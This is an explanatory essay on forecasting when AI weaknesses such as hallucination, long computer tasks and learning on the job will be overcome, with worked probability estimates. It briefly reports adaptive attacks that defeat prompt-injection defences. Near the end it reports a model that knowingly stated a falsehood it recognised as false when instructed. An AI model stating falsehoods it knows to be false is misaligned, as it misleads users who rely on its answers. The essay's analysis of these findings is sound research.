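A record of fast progress would count for little against a weakness that no system could ever overcome. Some researchers say they have proved that such weaknesses exist, and others reach the same conclusion from what they think meaning or reasoning requires. Developers have also worked on some weaknesses for more than ten years without removing them.

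### A proof that every model makes mistakes

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue that large language models have five limits that no increase in size can remove. One is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. Their main proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

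The proof assumes that every model is a program that gives a definite answer to every question, and that another program can list all the models in order. It can list the questions too, since each is a finite string of characters. The proof then chooses the correct answers so that each model gets one wrong. For question 1, the correct answer is one that model 1 doesn't give. For question 2, it is one that model 2 doesn't give, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

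| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on through an endless list, so every model on the list makes at least one mistake. Further training doesn't help, because the list includes every stage of every model's training.

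Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. Their rule for this step assigns only one question to each model, so the proof fails as written. Assigning questions to model 1, then to models 1 and 2, then to models 1, 2 and 3, and so on would repair it, because every model would then come up infinitely often. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version, in which every possible program answers infinitely many questions wrongly when judged against a single set of correct answers.

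### What the proof leaves open

The first version doesn't rule out a system that computes for longer. A program can get every question right by running the model with the same number as the question and choosing a different answer from the model's. This program isn't on the list because it needs more time than the listed programs take.

The stronger version covers every program, however long it runs, including a model that uses a calculator or has a second model check its work. But it relies on correct answers that no program could compute, so it doesn't apply to questions that a program can answer. Neither version covers a system that takes a measurement or gets information from a person, because both treat the answer as the output of a program that receives only the question.

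Other proofs apply to one design and lose their relevance when developers change it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and chose each word from the two before it. Suppose such a model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". It sees only "out of" in both cases, so it can't tell whether to write "her mind" or "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to modern models, which read the whole sentence.

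The diagonal proof also rules out only perfection. A program that stores the answers gets full marks on any finite benchmark, so the theorem is no reason to lower the probability of a 95% score on a 500-question test. Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th fails on infinitely many questions, but its users will see a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

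Suzuki and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. If those examples are all correct and there are enough of them, the chance of a wrong answer falls arbitrarily close to zero. But with 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the program needs more examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that patterns in real language would reduce the number. Their result shows that the diagonal argument doesn't rule out a low error rate, but not that a program can reach one with a practical amount of data.

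Mohsin and colleagues think that the limits affect ordinary use, because people ask models questions such as whether a loop in a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, someone could add a list of corrections and have the perfect method that Turing ruled out, so it must get infinitely many wrong. But most loops that programmers write are much easier than the worst case, and skilled programmers have no method that works for all loops either, so the proof doesn't affect a forecast that AI will check loops as well as they do. Proofs of this kind should lower a forecast's probability only if its resolution criteria require no errors on an unlimited range of questions, and few do.

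### Arguments about meaning and novelty

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give useful advice, because it has never connected these words with bears or sticks.

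Bender and Koller also made testable predictions. They gave GPT-2 the message about the bear and the unfinished sum "Three plus five equals", and it answered both badly. They argued that the sum would be beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which also learned only from text, proved this wrong within months. OpenAI's report on it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives a score of 100% on two-digit addition after a few examples. Current chatbots can also give sensible advice about bears, but many of them have learned from pictures and human feedback as well as text, so the argument doesn't cover them.

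A defender can reply that correct answers don't settle whether a system understands, because by Bender and Koller's definition a system could add correctly without connecting the words to anything. GPT-3's results then don't refute the argument, but the argument no longer predicts any particular failure. Someone can accept it in full and still expect models to pass every test of understanding that people devise.

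More recently, Felin and Sako argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* that an AI system cannot deal with situations far outside its past data, because its outputs depend on that data. One of their examples gives a model an alphabet in which "u" and "b" are swapped. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b", which people see easily but language models often missed. They also cite a puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. Many models answered one, leaving out Alice herself. Their third example is the first ARC-AGI set, on which they say people were still well ahead of every algorithm, including OpenAI's o3.

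ARC-AGI is the best test of the three because its creator, François Chollet, kept some of the puzzles off the internet. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set, so this failure didn't last. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-4 could solve problems with an altered alphabet when it could write and run code. The Alice puzzle is now so well known that only new variants would be a fair test.

The argument's main premise, that a model learned from past data, is also too weak to support its conclusion. A system that learns how to add from old examples can add two numbers that nobody has ever added before, because the procedure it learned works on new cases. Experiments are needed to find out how far models learn such procedures.

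Felin and Sako's larger claim is about decisions that go against the available evidence. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders believed that strangers would rent each other's homes when investors and hotel experts thought it implausible, and then ran experiments to find out. In their view, this kind of reasoning and experimenting "cannot be automated". The puzzles don't test that claim, nor do AI's recent results in mathematics, where a proof can settle the matter. A fair test would compare many unusual business ideas chosen by people and by AI, and would take years. Airbnb is a famous example because its founders turned out to be right, so the test would also have to include ideas that failed.

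### Confident false statements

Language models have stated falsehoods confidently for as long as the public has used them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

One cause is that some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model can know it only if it was in the training data. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many are missing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large collection are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the next birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the collection. For those people, the model can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones.

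Kalai and colleagues turn this into a minimum error rate for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Let s be the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact, N the number of examples, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. For birthdays, with probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

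s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Unlike the diagonal argument, this one gives a rate high enough for users to notice. Its assumptions are also more realistic, since base models' probabilities are often fairly accurate.

But the minimum doesn't apply to finished products. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, notes that developers' further training reduces false statements but makes the model's probabilities less accurate. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make up a birthday.

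"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the persistence of hallucination largely on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of a date therefore expects 0.1 points if it guesses and none if it admits that it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper marked answers simply as right or wrong. The paper proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and deducting points for errors accordingly. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

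In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects from law to software (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis later listed a best score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on its next leaderboard. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had removed the questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54.

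Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among all those it doesn't get right. Together with the score, this rate shows how often the model is wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%, which implies that it answered nearly a third of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. In eleven months, the share of wrong answers from the leading model fell to about a seventh of its earlier level, on a harder set of questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon answers, it is still wrong about 7% of the time.

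The hallucination rate can also mislead. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its score isn't among the top three, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right. On the older set, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%, which it could achieve only by declining to give a full answer to almost everything it didn't know. A forecast about false statements therefore needs to set a minimum number of right answers as well as a maximum number of wrong ones.

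Error rates are higher on other tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which asks 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming and follows each with two more. Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of references that didn't exist from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search is therefore better at stopping a model from inventing sources than at making it report them correctly.

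Everyday questions cause fewer problems, but the errors that remain are hard to spot. From mid-July 2026, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. But on 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result included the arrivals on 1 August. Both chatbots gave these answers as confidently as correct ones. Full Fact (2026) also found that several models repeated false claims from the internet even after Full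 Fact had published articles about those claims.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Szegedy and colleagues described a different weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). When they changed pictures too slightly for people to see, image classifiers named the wrong object. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on such attacks and defences against them.

Many defences worked only until someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference, and defeated six completely and one partly. Language models have the same problem with text written to make them ignore their instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers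 had reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower version of the problem. One standard test uses small photographs and limits how much an attacker may change each one. The best classifiers got less than 50% of the altered pictures right in 2017 and about 74% in 2024, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the later record. They estimate that people would get only about 90% right, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. Faults in the test therefore limit the possible score, as they do with SWE-bench Verified.

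### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a successful demonstration to a useful product. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about 5% of the way. Five finished a similar course the following year. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

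Musk's prediction failed, and Brin's was about three years too early. In October 2020 Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several cities. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. In 2026 people in several American cities can order a driverless ride, but nobody sells a car that can drive itself on any road in any weather.

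Whether AI has overcome this weakness therefore depends on the resolution criteria. In 2012, the same demonstration could have been the basis for a correct forecast that the public would be able to ride in a driverless taxi in at least one city by the end of 2020, and for a badly wrong one that such cars would replace most human drivers by then.

Part of the delay comes from how long it takes to show that a car is safe. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for every death on the road. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. By contrast, a developer can test a new language model on 500 mathematics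 problems in an afternoon.

### Weaknesses that shrink and weaknesses that don't

Models still make things up in 2026, as they did in 2023, but the leading model now does it much less often on the same kind of question. A forecaster told only that the weakness still exists could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

If a weakness is shrinking, the date it is overcome depends mainly on the level of success required. If developers halve an error rate every year, it takes a little over two years to fall from 50% to 10%, but another ten years to fall from 10% to 0.01%. Progress is equally fast throughout, but the weakness lasts a decade longer for someone who needs the lower rate than for someone who can accept 10%. The error rate never reaches zero under this assumption, so a forecast that errors will disappear entirely would never come true.

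The success of new attacks against new defences follows no such trend. Defences failed in much the same way in 2018 and 2025, so a forecaster cannot extrapolate a date for a solution. She has to estimate the chance of one in any given year, and after more than ten years of serious work that chance should be low. She should still allow for a sudden change, since many of the flat benchmark curves described earlier eventually rose sharply.

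The same name can cover both kinds of weakness. Classifiers have improved on the standard test of altered photographs, where the rules limit the attacker, but defences against attackers who can adapt have improved much less. Marcus's complaint about compositionality also covers both, because image models keep improving on any fixed set of prompts while critics can keep looking for harder ones.

### What the survivors share

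People usually attribute lasting weaknesses to a few features. The table compares each feature with the three cases above and gives an example of AI succeeding despite it.

| Feature | False statements | Altered inputs | Driverless cars | Success despite the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent who adapts | No | Yes | Rarely | Beating Go champions |
| No cheap way to score success | In part | No | Yes | Drawing the five pictures in Alexander's bet |
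| Scarce data | Yes, for rare facts | No | Yes, for rare accidents | The first ARC-AGI set |
| A demand for near-perfect reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| Physical action | No | No | Yes | Drone racing |

An opponent is a greater obstacle when it can study a fixed system and look for a single flaw than when it only tries to play well. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues later trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The same system could defeat the best human players and still lose to a strategy that a much weaker player could learn.

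Cheap scoring helps. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on Artificial Analysis' benchmark, describes a program that writes new questions from reliable documents, so developers can measure false statements at little cost. The best score rose quickly after the benchmark appeared, but this doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the rise. Models can also improve when scoring is expensive. People judged the pictures in Alexander's bet, and image models still improved enough for him to win.

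Developers can generate any number of puzzles like those in the first ARC-AGI set, so data is less scarce than the set's few examples of each rule suggest. A shortage is more serious when nobody can create realistic data, as with the birthday of someone who appears in no document. Even then, the model can look elsewhere or admit that it doesn't know.

Physical action makes testing slower and mistakes more serious, but a weakness can last without it, as two of the three cases involve none. In 2022 an AI-controlled drone won races against three human champions, but it flew on a track it had practised on in simulation, with none of the variety that a car meets in a city.

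Only the demand for near-perfect reliability applies to all three cases. This is partly a matter of definition, since any weakness will last longer if people don't count it as overcome until errors have almost disappeared. People set that standard where errors are dangerous, but models that fail it may already be good enough for uses where someone checks the results.

All five features come from looking back at weaknesses that lasted, which makes them seem more informative than they are. With enough features to choose from, anyone can find one that fits each lasting weakness. A proper test would start with a list of weaknesses from, say, 2020 and have people mark the features of each without knowing which ones lasted. Suppose 60% of the weaknesses that lasted required near-perfect reliability, compared with 30% of those that AI overcame. A forecaster who gave a weakness a 50% chance of lasting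 before considering this feature should raise her estimate to 67% if the weakness has it. If the feature were equally common in both groups, she should stay at 50%, however many of the lasting weaknesses had it.

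## Setting and qualifying a probability: three worked estimates

Each estimate is the probability that a weakness will be overcome between December 2026 and 31 December 2028. The three weaknesses are failing to complete long computer tasks, stating falsehoods confidently, and not learning from experience on the job.

The calculation reuses the earlier example, in which a quick weakness has a 75% chance of being overcome within two years and a stubborn one has a 9.75% chance. If the two-year base rate is B, the share of quick weaknesses is therefore (B − 9.75%)/65.25%. The calculation treats all weaknesses as quick if B is above 75% and all as stubborn if B is below 9.75%.

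All three estimates share one reference class, the six benchmarks in the earlier survival table. Weaknesses in this class have about a 21% chance of being overcome each year, or 38% over two years, which implies that 43% of them are quick. Each estimate also uses a second reference class closer to its own case.

After allowing for how long the weakness has already lasted, the forecaster adjusts for other evidence using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an observation is 1.5 times as likely when the weakness will be overcome in time as when it won't, she multiplies the odds by 1.5. A probability of 50% (odds of 1) then becomes 60% (odds of 1.5). These multipliers are judgements, but writing them down lets someone else change one and see how it affects the probability.

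### Completing long computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the system must submit an expenses claim through an old company portal, using evidence spread over emails, a bank account and an earlier claim. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the system has to do. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while full completion requires passing all of them.

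The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completion fell as tasks got longer, and none of the models compared by task length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. The models usually handled individual clicks and commands well, but they failed tasks because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work.

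Later scores are higher but hard to compare. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 44.33%. It also listed the same model, at the same effort setting, with 31.43%, with no explanation. Those two scores differ by 12.9 points, more than the 10.8 points between the lower score and Opus 4.8's 20.6%. Steel.dev, which tracks results from many sources, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading.

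The best like-for-like comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports five runs of each of three models on a corrected August release. Fable 5 completed 36.1% of the tasks, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%. The two Fable models scored zero whenever their safeguards intervened, which probably lowered their results. Neither leaderboard includes Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, so the best score on OSWorld 2.0 may already be higher.

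For this estimate, AI overcomes the weakness if one system fully completes at least 80% of all 108 tasks on the corrected August release. Someone other than the developer runs the test five times, and the score is the average. In each run, the system gets one attempt at each task, with at most 500 steps. These conditions rule out easier ways to reach 80%. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 tasks that run offline, and according to Steel.dev, OpenAI and Google also use an offline subset. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent use both shell commands and the screen, while the main official baselines typically use only the screen. The criteria allow both methods, as long as nobody helps the system.

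A system can complete a task fully and still make errors. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes an agent that uploads a software project as asked but exposes a secret key. The researchers check for such side effects separately. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores the steps as well as the final result, and Opus 5 got 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. A forecast about safe unsupervised work would need stricter criteria than these.

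The second reference class is the set of benchmarks that started between 20% and 60% in the earlier table of 2021 and 2025 forecasts. These are MMLU, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and the original OSWorld, and all four reached 80% within about two years. For OSWorld, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 83.4% for Opus 4.8, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows a best score of 90.2% in August 2026.

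Adding Laplace's imaginary success and failure turns four out of four into 5/6, or 83%. The four cases are not independent, since scores rose in the same period in three of them. OSWorld's tasks were also much shorter. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* notes that OSWorld's makers corrected more than 300 problems in 2025, which may have raised some scores.

The six benchmarks imply that 43% of cases are quick, while the second class, with its base rate of 83%, implies that all are. That class deserves more weight because its starting scores and threshold match this case. Counting it twice puts the share of quick cases at about 80%. OSWorld 2.0 has already lasted half a year, which reduces that share to 74% and gives a starting probability of 58%.

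Partial scores and the recent trend are both encouraging. On the tasks it didn't complete, Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 on the earlier release. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in September, the odds of completing a task rose by a factor of 1.27. At that rate, the score would reach 80% around the middle of 2028, which leaves little time to spare. However, the gain of 5.6 points has a standard error of up to 3 points, so the date could easily be wrong by a year or more. Together, the partial scores and the trend justify multiplying the odds by 1.8.

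Developers already report this score when they launch models, and programs do most of the marking, but both were also true of the reference cases, so neither justifies a further increase. The requirement to pass every checkpoint is a reason for caution, and 80% may be out of reach if more than a fifth of the tasks turn out to be faulty. These concerns justify a multiplier of 0.8.

The result is 67%. A reasonable range is from 41%, using only the six benchmarks, to 81%, using only the four closer cases.

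### The same weakness with a higher standard and less time

If the deadline moves to the end of 2027 but the required score stays at 80%, the starting probability falls to 38%. The trend now points to a date after the deadline, so partial success no longer raises the estimate. The only remaining adjustment is to multiply the odds by 0.8, which gives an estimate of 33%.

If the required score also rises to 90%, the reference classes must change too. None of the four closer benchmarks reached 90% within a year, which gives 1/6, or 17%. The six benchmarks give 21%. With the same weights as before, the starting probability is 15%. The trend does not reach 90% until the first half of 2029, and faults in just over a tenth of the tasks could prevent success. With multipliers of 0.7 for the trend and partial success and 0.6 for the strict standard, the estimate is 7%.

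| Full completion required | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | End of 2028 | 67% |
| 80% | End of 2027 | 33% |
| 90% | End of 2027 | 7% |

Two people could therefore accept every number in this calculation even if one says AI will "probably" master long computer tasks and the other says it "almost certainly won't".

### Confident false statements

This estimate uses AA-Omniscience v1.1, the test of difficult factual questions described earlier. Without web search, a system must answer at least 60% of the questions correctly and at most 1% wrongly. If Artificial Analysis replaces the questions, someone must run the new system on the old set. For a system that just met both thresholds, about one in 61 of the answers it gave would be false, compared with about one in 13 for the current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon.

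The second reference class contains the other two lasting weaknesses, driverless cars and altered pictures. Driverless cars took 11 years from the start of Google's project to a public taxi service, while altered pictures have remained a problem for 13 years. One success in a combined 24 years is about 4% a year, or 8% over two years. This is probably too low, because the two cases were chosen for having lasted. The estimate from the six benchmarks is probably too high, because passing them takes only 90%. Weighting the two classes equally gives a 21% share of quick weaknesses.

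Most earlier tests rewarded guessing, so only the year since AA-Omniscience appeared counts as a serious attempt. That gives a starting probability of 18%.

The trend is the strongest evidence in any of the three estimates. The leading model's share of wrong answers fell to about a seventh of its earlier level in eleven months, and that share now needs to fall from about 5% to 1%. Other evidence suggests slower progress, as Digitalic reports that false factual claims fell by 33% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, a fivefold reduction would take four generations of models, which could still fit into two years. A multiplier of 4 is reasonable if, say, 60% of weaknesses that are about to be overcome show a fall as large as the leading model's, compared with 15% of the others.

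The scoring rule, however, gives developers little incentive to meet the 1% limit, so the estimate uses a multiplier of 0.7. AA-Omniscience deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% sure. A developer who wants the highest score should therefore let the model answer when it is 60% sure, although many of those answers will be wrong. Anthropic found a change of this kind on the public part of the test, where Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, which left its overall score about the same.

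The demand for near-perfect reliability does not lower the estimate further, because the second reference class already reflects it. The estimate is 38%, with a range from 23% (using only the lasting weaknesses) to 52% (using only the benchmarks).

This covers only errors that a model makes when it answers from memory, so a system could meet the 1% limit and still contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anthropic also tested for this, and Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. When instructed to claim that the moon landing was faked, for example, it sometimes recognised in its reasoning that this was false but said it anyway.

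### Learning on the job

A new employee usually makes fewer mistakes after a few months, because she has learned how the office works. An AI system that starts every task afresh will repeat its mistakes until its developer releases a better model. To overcome this weakness, a system has to improve through its own experience after release, which it could do by keeping notes or updating its parameters.

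The closest available test is Continual Learning Bench, which Snorkel AI describes as measuring improvement over a sequence of connected tasks. The best result listed is an aggregate reward of +0.196, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a poor basis for a forecast about work, because the reward doesn't translate directly into fewer mistakes on the job and because the top three results come from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are several releases old.

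A clearer test would compare two copies of the same model in ten workplaces. One copy does 200 tasks in each workplace and receives the feedback that an employee would get. The other starts fresh but can read all the workplace's written instructions. Both then do the same 100 new tasks. The weakness counts as overcome if the experienced copy fails at most half as often as the fresh one in at least eight of the ten workplaces, and does no worse on a separate set of general tasks. Nobody may adjust the experienced copy by hand. The fresh copy gets the written instructions because otherwise the experienced copy could pass just by storing documents that anyone could have given it. The estimate assumes that an independent group runs such a trial before the deadline.

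The best argument for success by 2028 is that the necessary parts exist. Models can write notes and read them later, and Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on examples of a task can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. *RSIAgent* describes a related approach, in which an agent explores an unfamiliar environment to improve itself and is then compared with a baseline on the same tasks. A system that learned a company's habits would also be worth a lot to that company.

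On the other side, a system must notice a mistake before it can learn from it. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Notes also work better for facts, such as who approves invoices, than for skills that are hard to put into words. Updating the parameters could capture such skills, but training on new material can make a network worse at things it did well before, and each updated copy would need new safety tests. Few workplaces provide the thousands of clearly marked attempts that reinforcement learning often uses.

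The second reference class is Cotra's list of five harder tasks for 2026, such as organising a wedding, chosen because most of them also require long work that people have to judge. By mid-August, AI had zero or one success in 3.1 task-years, depending on how the disputed task is counted. That implies a yearly chance of between 0% and 32%. The midpoint, 16%, gives a 29% chance of success over two years. This figure is very rough, but the alternative is to rely only on benchmarks that programs can mark.

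Averaging the two classes gives a 36% share of quick weaknesses. Since early 2025, agents have been able to do tasks that take about an hour, so developers have had almost two years to work on this weakness. That counts as one year of serious effort in this estimate, because a developer that replaces its model every few months has less reason to teach the old one. The starting probability is 25%.

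The positive results on Continual Learning Bench justify a multiplier of 1.3. The difficulty of marking this kind of work justifies a multiplier of 0.8, since only one of the reference classes already reflects that difficulty. There isn't enough data to identify a trend. The two multipliers almost cancel out, so the estimate stays at 25%.

A range based only on the two reference classes would be too narrow here, because past effort is so uncertain. The estimate is 39% if the benchmarks are the right class and nobody has seriously tried yet, and 12% if Cotra's tasks are the right class and developers have tried for four years.

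The table shows where the numbers in all three estimates come from.

| Input | Source | Long computer tasks | False statements | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rate, six benchmarks | Measured | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Two-year rate, closer class | Measured, on few cases | 83% | 8% | 29% |
| Share of quick weaknesses | Judged | 80% | 21% | 36% |
| Years of serious effort so far | Judged | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
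| Starting probability | Calculated | 58% | 18% | 25% |
| Partial success and trend | Judged | × 1.8 | × 4 | × 1.3 |
| Effort and ease of scoring | Judged | × 1 | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |
| Features of lasting weaknesses | Judged | × 0.8 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Estimate | Calculated | 67% | 38% | 25% |
| Range | Calculated | 41–81% | 23–52% | 12–39% |

Even the measured rates depend on a judgement about which cases to compare, and the chances for quick and stubborn weaknesses are invented. A reader who disagrees with an estimate can look for the row they dispute. For false statements, it will probably be the multiplier of 4, without which the estimate would be 13%.

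### How to word the result

A careful estimate is of little use if it is reported without its conditions. An agent called Sai had a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel.dev gives its full completion rate as 28.25%, so a person would have had to finish or correct nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, writes instead that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of them without human help.

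The gap can be even wider. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the individual criteria on a benchmark of legal work, but met all the criteria on only 19.09% of the tasks. "AI does 91% of legal work" and "AI fails 81% of legal tasks" would both be misleading summaries of this result.

A qualified claim about the present includes the model, the date, the test and the level of success. A claim about the future adds a deadline and a probability. It usually refers to any system of a stated kind, because nobody knows which model will succeed.

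| Loose claim | Qualified claim |
|---|---|
| AI cannot do long computer tasks. | In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's own test. There is about a 33% chance that no system will reach 80% in an independent test by the end of 2028. |
| AI will soon do office work. | There is about a 67% chance (range 41–81%) that a system will fully complete 80% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks by the end of 2028, and about a 7% chance that one will complete 90% by the end of 2027. |
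| AI will always make things up. | In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% of AA-Omniscience v1.1 wrongly. There is about a 38% chance that by the end of 2028 a system will get at most 1% wrong and at least 60% right. |
| AI cannot learn on the job. | There is about a 25% chance (range 12–39%) that by the end of 2028 experience will halve a released model's failures in eight of ten workplaces, if someone runs the trial. |

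The first two rows describe the same evidence, and the qualified versions don't contradict each other or make claims about a whole ability. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis) describes a newer benchmark that also covers phones and other operating systems, and reports significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks. A system could pass 80% on OSWorld 2.0 and still fail many of those long tasks.

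In speech, "about two in three" is better than "67%", which suggests more precision than the inputs allow. "Likely" is worse than either, because different people take it to mean very different probabilities.

### What would change the estimates

A forecaster should write down in advance which results would change her estimate, and by how much. For OSWorld 2.0, she could use the best independent score at the end of 2027.

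| Best full completion by the end of 2027 | Chance of this result | Estimate for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 33% | 100% |
| 60% to 79% | 40% | 65% |
| Below 60% | 27% | 30% |

The average of the three later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, matches today's 67%. If she learned only that no system had reached 80% by then, her estimate should fall to 51%.

Other evidence could change these estimates sooner. The OSWorld 2.0 estimate should rise if models begin to complete the longest tasks, which the models in the June paper never did. It should fall if an audit finds that many tasks are faulty or if newer models gain only partial credit. A popular benchmark that deducted several points for each wrong answer would be a reason to raise the false-statement estimate, because it would give developers an incentive to meet the 1% limit. A run of new models that answer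 more questions and make more errors, as Mythos 5.1 did, would be a reason to lower it.

For learning on the job, even a small independent trial comparing an experienced copy of the AI with a fresh one would improve the estimate more than further argument would. The estimate should rise if the experienced copy's advantage keeps growing with the number of tasks, and fall if the advantage disappears once the fresh copy can read the same documents.

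She should revise an estimate whenever a leading model gets a comparable score, the test changes or someone publishes an audit. She should also revise it on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, because nobody announces a period without progress.

### When the less likely outcome should decide

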